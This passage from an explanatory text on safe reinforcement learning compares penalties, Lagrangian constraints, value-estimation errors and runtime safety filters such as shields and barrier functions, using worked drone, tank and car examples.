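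A fixed penalty has a further weakness when the designer permits some risk. If the drone from the earlier example has a risk-free longer route and a budget of 0.02 expected crashes, the best policy takes the short route 40% of the time. With a penalty below 60, the drone always takes the short route, and with a penalty above 60, it never does. At exactly 60, both routes are worth 86, so every mixture is equally good, including always taking the short route, which exceeds the budget. No penalty therefore singles out the 40% mixture. Massiani and colleagues prove the same point with a two-state example and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that permit some risk.

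### Training under a constraint

Constrained training adjusts the penalty during learning. The mathematical model is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its expected return while keeping its expected total cost J within the budget d. A common method combines the two aims in one expression:

expected return − λ × (J − d)

Training searches for the policy that maximizes this expression and the λ, zero or above, that minimizes it. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022) explain in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* that λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, acts as the weight of the cost relative to the reward.

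*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical rule for updating the multiplier, where η is a step size:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J − d))

λ rises when the cost is over budget, so violations are penalized more heavily. When the cost is under budget, λ falls or stays at zero, and the agent can pursue more reward.

Suppose the two-route drone finds its best policy after every update to λ. With λ at 0, it takes the short route and averages 0.05 crashes, which is 0.03 over budget, so λ rises. Once λ passes 60, the drone switches to the safe route. This puts it 0.02 under budget, so λ falls until the drone switches back. λ rises by 0.03η per update on the short route and falls by 0.02η on the safe one, so the drone spends 40% of the updates on the short route.

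Averaged over training, this is the best mixture. But engineers deploy a single frozen version of the policy, which will either always or never take the short route. If it always does, the drone will have two and a half times the permitted number of crashes.

A neural network's policy changes more gradually, but it still fluctuates. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) tested agents in *HASARD*, a benchmark based on the video game Doom, and found that the constant adjustment of λ prevented them from meeting their limits consistently. Agents did meet their limits when the adjustment also took into account how fast the cost was changing and the accumulated error. In one task, where agents collect weapons and incur a cost for carrying too much, the agent with this steadier multiplier earned 7% less reward than an unconstrained agent and incurred less than half the cost.

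### Returns and costs with and without a constraint

CRAX offers a more recent comparison. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. They repeated each 500-million-step training run ten times and averaged the final policies' results over 128 episodes. The table compares ordinary PPO with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier, on five tasks at the easiest level.

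| Task | Return without constraint | Cost without constraint | Return with constraint | Cost with constraint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reaching goals among hazards | 36.6 | 100.4 | 34.3 | 24.9 |
| Reaching a target with a robot arm | 205.9 | 84.8 | 100.2 | 23.9 |
| Moving forward under a speed limit | 5,376.4 | 1,153.0 | 2,442.8 | 12.0 |
| Walking without using two of six feet | 16.8 | 59.5 | 15.5 | 9.6 |
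| Walking along a path with hazard zones | 8,262.4 | 15.0 | 8,974.3 | 16.6 |

On four of the five tasks, the unconstrained agent far exceeded the limit. The constraint reduced the return by 6% in the task with goals and hazards but by about half in the robot arm task. On the fifth task, a path with hazard zones, the unconstrained agent already stayed within the limit, so the constraint made no difference to safety.

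In the goal task, PPO-Lagrangian incurred a cost of 24.9 against a limit of 25. When the researchers changed the limit to 15 or 35, its cost changed to match. Three constrained methods ended within about 1.5 units of the limit under almost all the training settings the researchers tried on this task and a block-pushing task. Another method had a cost of only 5.4 in the goal task, but it earned a lower return than PPO-Lagrangian. The drone calculation predicts this pattern if policies can earn more reward by incurring more cost.

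Where unsafe behavior doesn't earn more reward, agents gain nothing by using up the cost budget. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the budget made little difference to its agents' returns in most tasks with a speed limit. In two of these tasks, its method earned higher returns than the others with almost no safety cost.

The trained agents were not optimal, so the figures do not show exactly how much return an agent must give up to be safe. At the middle level of the goal task, the unconstrained PPO agent had a return of 30.0 and a cost of 97.3, while the best constrained agent had a return of 73.3 and a cost of 24.6. A constraint cannot increase the highest possible return, so the unconstrained agent must have fallen far short of it. Some of its violations may therefore have come from poor learning rather than from the reward.

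An adjustable multiplier kept costs below the limit more reliably than a fixed penalty. When the researchers subtracted each unit of cost from the reward, agents stayed below the limit on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the multiplier during training, stayed below it in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, and in the remaining one its cost was 25.3. But it often earned much less reward than unconstrained PPO. In the goal task at the hardest level, its return was 7.0, compared with 25.7. These costs are averages, so a single episode could still exceed the limit.

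Very small cost limits are harder to meet. *CRAX* allows 25 units of cost per episode, which is far looser than a requirement never to fail. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tests with a limit of 0.5 in six simple environments. PPO-Lagrangian did not settle on a policy in any of them within a million steps, probably because its multiplier adjusted too slowly. Constrained policy optimisation, which limits the cost at each policy update, succeeded in two. Training was much shorter than in CRAX, and each result averages only three runs. The tests also compared these methods with the paper's own, a shield, which learned much faster in those two environments.

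## When the policy has learned wrong values

Even if the designers get the objective right, so that the best possible policy is safe, the agent still has to estimate action values from experience. If it overestimates the value of an unsafe action, it may take that action even with exploration switched off, although a safe action has a higher true value.

### The highest of many noisy estimates

An agent chooses between a safe action worth 10 and an unsafe one worth 4. It has taken the safe action so often that its estimate of that action's value is exact. It has seldom tried the unsafe action, so its estimate there is 4 plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. There is an 11.5% chance that this estimate exceeds 10, in which case a greedy agent takes the unsafe action.

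With 20 such unsafe actions and independent errors, the chance that at least one looks better than the safe action is

1 − 0.885²⁰ ≈ 0.91

Each of the 20 estimates is right on average, but the highest of them averages about 13.3. This effect is called maximisation bias. *QSIM* (2026) gives an upper bound on it for M equally good actions whose estimates have normal errors with standard deviation σ:

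bias ≤ σ × √(2 ln M)

For 20 actions and a standard deviation of 5, the bound is 12.2, and the actual bias is 9.3.

Q-learning spreads overestimates from state to state because it updates an action's value using the highest estimate in the next state. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by keeping two sets of estimates, trained on different experience. One set picks the best next action and the other supplies its value, so an overestimate in the first set is unlikely to recur in the second.

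Neural networks make the two sets of estimates hard to separate. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained agents on 57 Atari games and compared the agents' predicted returns with their actual returns. Double DQN, an established method, takes its second set from an older copy of the same network. It overestimated returns in every game but one. The researchers' own method, which trains both sets, reduced the overestimation in 42 games. When they gave each set its own network, the agents often underestimated returns instead.

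These games have no safety requirement, and an agent that overrates every action equally still picks the right one. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that errors in reward values do no harm as long as the ranking of actions stays the same, whereas underestimating costs can produce an unsafe policy. An agent that has exceeded its cost budget looks for actions with a low estimated cost, so it tends to favour actions whose cost it underestimates.

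*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports this error in two constrained training methods. The agents' cost estimates were consistently lower than the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy, so actions that earned a high reward but broke the limit looked safe. The policies were still learning, so the measurements don't show how many violations would remain after freezing them.

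### Failures too rare to appear in training

Suppose an action earns 2 more than its safe alternative but causes a failure in one episode out of 1,000, with a penalty of 10,000. The expected penalty is 10, so the action is worse than the alternative by 8. An agent that takes it in 1,000 training episodes has a 37% chance of never seeing the failure:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The agent then estimates the risky action's value as 2 higher than the safe one's. A penalty a thousand times larger would make no difference, because the agent never incurred it. In 26% of such training runs, the agent sees two or more failures and overestimates the risk, which does no harm because it should avoid the action anyway.

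Random testing can miss rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. After about 300,000 training episodes, the median agent fell once every 110,000 episodes. A test with randomly chosen starting positions would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of detecting a fall. The researchers also compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different stages of training. Random testing found no falls in 36 of them, so it could not show which of those was the most reliable.

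### Conditions that change after training

An agent can also learn correct values for its training environment and then operate under different conditions, which is called distribution shift. Suppose the two-route drone has a crash penalty of 300 and a permitted crash risk of 3%. It trains in calm weather, when the short route has a 1% crash risk. The short route is worth 90 and the safe route 86, so the drone rightly takes the short one. Wind then raises the short route's risk to 5%. The route is now worth only 74, but if the drone can't detect the wind, its frozen policy still values it at 90.

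Training under a safety limit does not prevent this, because the agent learns to meet the limit in the training environment. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight safe learning methods on simulated diabetes patients, with agents that recommended insulin doses and meals. Patients differed in traits such as insulin sensitivity, which the agents could not observe directly. Across three types of diabetes treatment and three age groups, policies that met their safety limits on the training patients frequently violated them on new ones.

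The researchers then added a runtime filter that predicted each patient's blood glucose and made risky recommendations less likely. For two of the strongest methods, the time patients spent in the healthy glucose range rose by 13–14%. The filter did not change the policies, so they still rated the risky recommendations as highly as before. The filter's predictions also came from a learned model, but that model adjusted to each patient using the patient's own data.

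### Goals that come apart

Sometimes the training environment does not distinguish the intended goal from another one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent still acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

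Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how much of the training data must distinguish two goals for a policy to learn the intended one. A simulated mouse received a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes, the cheese was in the top left corner, so going to the corner worked just as well as looking for the cheese. The researchers varied the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere, then tested the trained policies on 256 such mazes. With standard training, the mouse went to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a second task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

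The reward was correct in every maze, but ignoring the cheese rarely reduced it. If the reward in a maze is at most 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in a fraction α of mazes, a policy that always goes to the corner has an average return at most α below the best possible. Training that stops within ε of the best possible return can therefore stop at this policy if α ≤ ε.

One remedy is to choose training mazes with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's return and the best return possible in that maze. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on more of those mazes. In the first task, all the regret-based methods taught the mouse to find the cheese when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese away from the corner. But these methods need good estimates of the best possible return. In a third task, with keys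 and chests, a method that relied on poor estimates did worse than standard training.

These experiments demonstrate wrong goals but not unsafe actions, because nobody is harmed when the mouse misses its cheese. A drone that had learned to fly towards the sign above a landing pad, instead of towards the pad itself, would be dangerous if someone moved the sign to a busy road.

### Dangers that the sensors miss

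Two situations can look identical to an agent when only one is dangerous. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 5 for tilting an opaque bottle and a penalty of 20 for a spill, and one bottle in ten is full and will spill if tilted. The average value of tilting is 3, so the robot tilts every bottle, including the full ones, for which the value is −15. Its estimate of 3 is correct given what it can see. More training with the same camera would not help it pick out the full bottles.

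*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. The robot used reinforcement learning to estimate how safe each action was, and lifted the pan when the estimate became too low. The wax overheated in 17 of 20 trials when the robot had only a colour camera, and in none when it also had an infrared camera.

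The learned component in this experiment was a safety filter, not a task policy, but a policy with the same camera would lack the same information. A simple classifier was also used to test how well the colour images revealed overheating. It labelled 87% of them correctly, but its accuracy was only 63% when safe and unsafe images counted equally.

Hidden state is a common problem in practice. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found clear problems of this kind in 20 papers and lesser ones in another 20. According to the review, the resulting weaknesses often appear only after training.

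### Exploitation or mere error

An unsafe action counts as exploitative even when the agent has misjudged it, because the agent still takes the action it rates best. But the right fix depends on whether the agent is mistaken. Better estimates would help a drone that underestimates the risk of a crash, but not one that accepts crashes because the penalty is too low.

Because the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, it still avoids an unsafe action whose value is underestimated, but it acts unsafely if an overestimate makes one look better than every safe action. In the example with 20 unsafe actions, halving the standard deviation to 2.5 reduces the chance that an unsafe action looks best from 91% to 15%. With 200 unsafe actions and the same standard deviation of 2.5, the chance is 81%.

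This selection effect matters most when errors are random. A wrong goal or a missing sensor can distort many estimates in the same direction, so an agent may choose badly even if only one of its available actions is unsafe.

An agent that keeps learning can correct some of its errors, because it takes an action it has overrated and observes the result. But it has to cause the harm to learn from it, and if the failure is rare, it may take the action many times before anything goes wrong.

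### Pessimistic estimates and ensembles

A pessimistic agent lowers its value estimates for actions it is uncertain about. In the example with 20 unsafe actions, subtracting one standard deviation from each uncertain estimate reduces the chance of an unsafe choice from 91% to 24%, and subtracting two reduces it to 1.4%. But the agent also passes up good actions it has rarely tried. If an unfamiliar safe action were worth 14 and had the same uncertainty, the agent that subtracts two standard deviations would prefer it to the familiar one only 11.5% of the time.

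This requires a measure of uncertainty, which an ensemble can provide. Engineers train several networks to estimate the same value and treat disagreement among the networks as a sign of uncertainty. *Don't Trade Off Safety* uses this approach for costs, adding a multiple of the estimates' standard deviation to their average. The paper acknowledges that this leaves fewer policies to choose from.

Disagreement reveals only the errors that the networks don't share. If they all learn from the same 1,000 failure-free episodes, they may all rate the action as harmless. If they all use the same colour camera, none of them can measure the temperature of the wax. Similarly, in the Atari results, a second estimate from a copy of the same network did not remove the bias.

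Gao and colleagues make their agent pessimistic only near known dangers. It stores the unsafe states it has visited and raises its cost estimates in similar states. In eight simulated tasks, this reduced violations while keeping returns about as high as those of the comparison methods. Adding a fixed amount to the cost instead worked less well. Adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3, so more pessimism does not always make an agent safer.

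A memory of past dangers doesn't protect against new ones. This also limits an earlier method, from *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022). Its agents record every catastrophic action and block it from then on. They can share the list so that no agent repeats another's mistake, but one agent still has to make each mistake first.

### Adversarial testing

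Adversarial testing searches for situations in which a trained policy fails. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict failures, using data from earlier versions of an agent, which failed more often. They then tested the final agent in the starting situations that the network rated most dangerous. For the median humanoid, this search found a fall after 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For a simulated racing car, finding a failure took 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

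The method works only if the final agent fails in ways that resemble the failures of its earlier versions. The search also covered only starting situations that could have occurred in training, so it provides little evidence of how the agent would behave under changed conditions. A simpler search, which repeated the situations where the agent had failed during training, found no failures for one of the humanoids. That agent had learned to handle those situations but could still fall in others.

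*BlinkMimic* (2026) builds the search for failures into the training of a simulated humanoid that imitates recorded movements. It regularly tests the policy under planned deployment conditions, records where the humanoid fails, and then starts 15% of its training runs at or shortly before those points. Failures recorded during ordinary training work less well for this purpose, because the training policy includes random variation and can fail in different places.

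After a failure is found, the policy still has to be repaired and then tested again, because the repair produces a new policy. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) adds that methods for estimating rare risks can cause many failures during testing, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. Testing in a simulator avoids that danger but misses any failure that the simulator does not reproduce.

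## How a runtime filter judges a proposed action

Larger penalties, better estimates and adversarial tests are all meant to make the policy itself safe. A runtime filter leaves the policy unchanged and checks each proposed action against a separate specification of what must never happen. It passes on only the actions that meet the specification. The filter doesn't use the policy's ratings, so a high rating doesn't help an unsafe action pass.

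*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides a filter into three parts: a monitor that decides whether an action preserves safety, an intervention scheme that overrides actions that fail this check, and a fallback policy that can keep the system safe on its own. The monitor passes an action only if the fallback policy would still work afterwards. So if the fallback policy works in the system's starting state, a safe action is always available, however bad the proposed actions are.

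### Before or after the choice

Engineers can place the filter before or after the policy chooses an action. In pre-shielding, the filter gives the policy a list of the safe actions in the current state, and the policy chooses from that list. For example, the two-route delivery drone rates the short route at 86.5 and the safe route at 86. But the short route has a 5% crash risk, so a filter with a 3% risk limit leaves it off the list, and the drone takes the safe route.

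In post-shielding, the policy chooses freely and the filter replaces the choice if it is unsafe. In the basic version by Alshiekh and colleagues, the replacement is an arbitrary safe action, fixed in advance for each state. They also propose that the policy rank actions and the filter take the first safe one. If the ranking covers every action, the result is the same as when the policy picks its top-rated action from a list of safe ones.

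A policy that chooses actions at random needs a slightly different correction. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that removes the unsafe actions and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If a drone would fly north with probability 0.6, east with 0.3 and west with 0.1, and north is unsafe, the filtered drone flies east with probability 0.75 and west with 0.25.

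Pre-shielding requires a policy that can take a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, as versions of PPO and deep Q-learning can. Post-shielding works with any finished policy, because the filter needs only the state and the proposed action. It also suits continuous actions such as a steering angle, where the filter cannot list every safe choice. The two placements affect training differently, but both keep unsafe actions from reaching the environment.

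### Computing the safe actions in advance

If a system has a finite number of states, engineers can work out the safe actions for each state before the agent starts. They need a specification and a model of the environment.

A specification can depend on the past as well as the present. "The tank never overflows" depends only on the water level, but "a valve that opens stays open for three seconds" also depends on how long ago the valve opened. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore translate the specification into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one at a time and stores only what it needs to detect a violation. For the valve, the automaton is a small counter that tracks the time since it opened.

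The model has to include everything the environment might do, but it doesn't need probabilities and can omit whatever doesn't affect safety. Jansen and colleagues built a safety model for the video game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. They left out which dots remained, which reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹².

Engineers then combine the two. Each combined state pairs a state of the model with a state of the automaton, for instance a water level with a valve setting and the seconds left on the counter. They treat the result as a game in which the agent picks an action and the environment picks the worst outcome that the model allows. The following procedure finds the states in which the agent can no longer avoid losing:

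1. Mark every failure state.
2. Mark every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome in a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The first round of step 2 marks the states from which the environment can force a failure in one move. The second round adds those from which it can do so in two moves, and so on. The procedure ends because the number of states is finite. The unmarked states are the safe set, and the filter permits an action if all its possible outcomes are in that set.

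This rule always leaves the agent at least one permitted action, because step 2 marks any state in which every action has a marked outcome. An agent that starts in the safe set and takes only permitted actions therefore stays there forever, as long as the environment behaves only in ways the model allows.

The filter also blocks an action only if the action could lead to a state from which the environment can force a failure. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this property, which they call minimal interference. For any blocked action, they construct an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, and in which taking the action would create a risk that no later choice could remove.

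### A tank with a slow valve

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds to reduce wear.

The agent's task is to save energy. It has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, because it is not given this relationship. The filter's model does not include the heater.

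Suppose the agent decides once a second, and a level of 100 counts as failure. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in every second and nothing flows out. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, a level of 98 is doomed, because it could reach 100. If it has to stay open for two more, 96 is doomed, because the level could reach 98 with one second to go.

Now suppose the valve is closed and the level is 94. Opening the valve could raise the level to 96 with two more seconds before it can close, which is a doomed state, so the filter blocks the action. The state at 94 is not doomed, since the agent can leave the valve closed. At 93, the worst case after opening is 95, 97 and then 99, at which point the valve can close. The filter therefore permits opening at 93 but not above it.

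A filter that checked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 97, because the level could not exceed 99 by the next decision. But the valve would then have to stay open for two more seconds, and the tank could overflow.

The lower limit works the same way. Closing the valve at a level of 3 could empty the tank within three seconds, whereas closing it at 4 leaves at least 1 litre. The filter therefore doesn't let the agent close the valve when the level is below 4. If the level falls to 1 while the valve is closed, the filter opens it. At least as much water then flows in as out, so the level can't fall further. Between 4 and 93, the agent can open or close the valve, subject to the three-second rule.

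The combined game has 602 states. One represents every violation of the specification, and another represents every event the model excludes. Most states are safe, so the filter seldom has to restrict the agent.

### Limits on the probability of failure

If the requirement allows a small risk of failure, a probabilistic shield calculates a risk for each action instead of assuming the worst outcome. Let x_h(s) be the lowest probability of failure within h steps that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 if s is a failure state. For any other state, it is 0 when h = 0, and for larger h

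x_h(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x_{h−1}(s′)

The sum is the risk of a single action, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Engineers start with h = 0 and use the results for each horizon to calculate the next. The filter permits an action if its risk is at most ε.

Suppose a drone in cell 3A has two moves left, and a southwest wind blows it off course 5% of the time. If it heads east, it reaches 4A with probability 0.95 and 4B with probability 0.05. If it heads north, it reaches 3B with probability 0.95 and 4B with probability 0.05. Assume that the safest last move has a crash risk of 5% from 4A or 4B and no risk from 3B. The risks are then

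east: 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.05

north: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

With a limit of 0.05, the filter permits both moves. With a limit of 0.03, it permits only the move north. With a limit of 0, it permits neither, and the drone has to find a risk-free move south or west.

A fixed risk limit can block every available action. For example, a limit of 0.05 blocks all three actions if their risks are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends defining a fallback for this case, such as braking, landing or taking the safest action available.

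Jansen and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each action with the safest one. Their shield permits an action if

δ × risk of the action ≤ lowest available risk

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.5, it permits any action with at most twice the lowest risk, which in the example means those with risks of 0.10 and 0.15. With δ at 1, it permits only the safest action, and with δ at 0, it permits everything.

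This relative limit always permits at least one action, but it does not keep the risk low. In a state where the safest action has a 45% risk, a δ of 0.5 permits an action with a 90% risk. The limit can also be too strict, because if the safest action has no risk, any δ above 0 blocks every action with even a tiny risk.

How far ahead the filter looks matters as well as the limit. The Pac-Man shield looked ten steps ahead. In a small maze with one ghost, it raised the share of training games the agent won from 4% to 84%. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop the ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man.

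### A drone in the wind

The delivery experiment described earlier, from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used pre-shields with risk limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. For comparison, the researchers also trained an agent without a shield.

Although collisions reduced its reward, that agent learned the shortest route, which went through the narrowest passage, where the risk of hitting a building was relatively high. Lower limits led to fewer collisions during training, but a limit of 0 required a detour around the buildings, which lowered the final reward.

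The agents with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 also earned more than the one without a shield. This suggests that taking the risky route was not the best policy even for reward alone, and that the unshielded agent had overestimated its value. The shields kept the agents off that route without having to correct the estimate.

### Why a limit on each action does not limit the total

A filter that judges each action separately can let the total risk exceed the limit, because at every decision it assumes that the agent will be careful afterwards. If every decision carries a new risk of 1%, the probability of at least one failure in 100 decisions is

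1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Heck and colleagues prove that even keeping track of the risks already taken does not fully solve the problem. For example, a coin toss might send an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and an action that is certain to fail, where the total probability of failure may not exceed 0.5. A policy that fails in one room and acts safely in the other meets the limit, whichever room it fails in, but a policy that fails in both rooms exceeds it.

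The filter observes only the room that the agent enters. If it permits the failing action in both rooms, it doesn't block the third policy, which fails every time. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. So no filter can guarantee the limit without interfering with some policy that already meets it. This conflict disappears when the limit is zero, because a policy can then meet the limit only by avoiding failure in both rooms.

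Heck and colleagues describe two ways to settle the conflict, which differ in what the filter assumes about the room it cannot observe. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted safely there. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken so far, weighting the risk of each decision by the probability of reaching it. In the example, the failing action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is within the limit, so the shield permits it in either room. This shield never blocks a policy that meets the limit, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit.

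The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have failed in the other room. This assumed failure already uses up the whole limit of 0.5, so the shield blocks the failing action in both rooms. It always enforces the limit, but in the researchers' experiments it permitted only the actions that a never-fail shield would permit. The optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

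A better compromise is to decide in advance to permit the failing action in one room and block it in the other. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, because it cannot permit any more policies without exceeding the risk limit. They build one gradually from records of what agents tried to do. For each recorded choice, they calculate the highest total risk that any policy could reach if the shield also permitted that choice, and they permit it only if that risk stays within the limit. The order matters, because permitting a risky but useless choice early may leave too little of the allowed risk for a useful one.

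The method can also run while the agent is operating. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time and may permit it from the next episode on. Changing the rules during an episode would break the guarantee. In the example, a shield that did so would permit the failing action in whichever room the agent entered, and an agent that tried it in both rooms would always fail.

These shields enforce the total limit but need records of the agent's past choices, and a permissive shield may need many of them. A limit on each action needs only the current state, so it is easier to compute and store.

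### A car approaching a wall

A car can have any speed and be any distance from a wall, so a filter cannot store a separate answer for each state. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes three ways to represent the safe set in such systems. Reachability analysis computes it explicitly, which becomes impractical for systems with many variables. A barrier function describes it with a formula. A predictive filter checks whether a safe continuation exists from the current state, without computing the set.

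Suppose a car is 50 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s², and its policy chooses a new acceleration every half second. The policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². The filter calculates how far the car would travel before stopping if it accelerated at that rate for half a second and then braked as hard as possible.

During the half second, the car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another 21² / (2 × 5) = 44.1 metres. The total is 54.35 metres, so the filter rejects the action.

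If the car coasts instead, it travels 10 metres at a constant speed and needs another 40 to stop. This adds up to exactly 50 metres, so coasting is just permitted. (A real filter would add a safety margin.) For any acceleration a, the distance needed is

50 + 2.125a + 0.025a²

which exceeds 50 metres for every a above 0. Coasting is therefore the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

Half a second later, the car is 40 metres from the wall and still moving at 20 m/s. It now needs all 40 metres to stop, so the filter permits only full braking until the car stands still.

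### Switching to a backup policy

Once the filter has found that accelerating is unsafe, it has to choose another action, and one option is to hand control to a backup policy. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a policy with a known set of safe resting states. The policy must keep the system in that set once it is there, and must bring the system there safely from nearby states within a fixed time. For the car, the backup policy is full braking, and the resting states are those in which the car is stopped in front of the wall.

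In model predictive shielding, the filter simulates one step of the main policy followed by the backup policy. If the simulated car stops without hitting the wall, the filter allows the proposed action. Otherwise, it applies the backup policy for the next step. So when the main policy proposes to accelerate at 50 metres, the car brakes fully rather than coasting.

This is safe but can be jerky. After half a second of full braking, the car is 40.6 metres from the wall at 17.5 m/s. If the policy keeps proposing to accelerate, the filter rejects the proposal twice more and keeps braking. By the fourth decision, the car is doing 12.5 m/s with 25.6 metres left, and accelerating would need only 24.7 metres, so the filter allows it. At the fifth decision, it has to brake again. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) calls this kind of oscillation chattering,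 which arises when a policy keeps proposing actions that would break a constraint and the filter keeps stopping them.

The simulation must end in a resting state, because one that stops too early can miss a crash, as in the earlier example of the car and the cliff. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) therefore distinguishes a backup policy, which guarantees recovery to a safe resting set, from a general fallback policy, which may only have passed a check over a limited time.

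A backup policy can also make a filter reject safe actions. The filter allows an action only if the backup would work afterwards, even if the main policy would have been safe without it. For example, if the only backup is to brake in a straight line, the filter rejects actions that leave the car too close to a wall to stop, although it could still swerve around the wall.

Kim and colleagues show how much this can matter with a simulated robot in a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly passes through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's backup policy is to hide in a side pocket. With model predictive shielding, the robot retreated to the pocket each time the obstacle approached and never reached its goal.

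The researchers compared model predictive shielding with a filter called gatekeeper, which checks many possible times for switching to the backup. If the robot can safely follow its main policy for six seconds and then switch, gatekeeper lets it continue, even if switching after a tenth of a second would fail. With gatekeeper, the robot hid from the obstacle once, left the pocket when a later switch had become safe, and reached the goal. Averaged over five trials, it followed its main policy in 87.5% of steps, compared with 55.3% under model predictive shielding.

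Gatekeeper accepts the main policy in every state where model predictive shielding does, as long as the switching times it checks include the only one model predictive shielding checks. Like all filters of this type, it still depends on a good backup policy and an accurate simulation.

### Planning a way out

A predictive safety filter does not rely on one fixed manoeuvre. It searches for a sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{H−1} that keeps the system safe and takes it to a resting set within H steps. Among all such sequences, a basic version chooses one whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed action:

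minimise ‖u₀ − u_proposed‖²

The filter applies u₀ and repeats the search at the next step. If the proposed action is safe, u₀ is that action. In the car example, u₀ is coasting, and four seconds of braking follow it.

A short planning horizon makes this filter more cautious without making it less safe. Coasting and then stopping takes 4.5 seconds, or nine steps. If the filter could plan only eight steps ahead, it would find no plan that begins with coasting and ends at rest, so it would have to brake fully at once even though coasting is safe.

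Sometimes the search finds no new plan, for instance because the allowance for model errors leaves too little room. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), the filter keeps the last successful plan for this case. The system follows the rest of that plan to the resting set unless the filter finds a new one on the way.

Model predictive shielding can be seen as a simpler version of the same idea. It simulates a fixed backup policy, whereas a predictive filter solves an optimisation problem at every step. The predictive filter can therefore find ways to stay safe that the fixed backup would miss, and it can correct an action slightly instead of replacing it.

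### Barrier functions

A barrier function B assigns each state a number that is zero or above in the states the filter protects and negative elsewhere. The filter limits how fast this number may fall. In a common form, the condition is

rate of change of B ≥ −k × B

where k is a positive constant. When B is large, it may fall quickly. As B approaches zero, it has to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. The system therefore never crosses the boundary, provided that some available action always satisfies the condition.

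For the car, a suitable function is the distance that would remain after a full stop. If d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed, then

B = d − v²/10

At 50 metres and 20 m/s, B is 10 metres. The condition then limits the acceleration to

a ≤ 5 × (kB/v − 1)

With k = 2 per second, the limit is 0, so the filter replaces the proposed acceleration with coasting. With k = 1, the limit is −2.5, so the car starts to brake gently. A smaller k makes the filter intervene earlier and more smoothly. When B reaches zero, the limit is −5, or full braking, for any value of k.

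Finding a valid function is the hard part. The distance d alone would not work, because it is still positive when the car is one metre from the wall at 20 m/s and can no longer stop. Kim and colleagues warn that constraining position is not enough when the available forces are limited.

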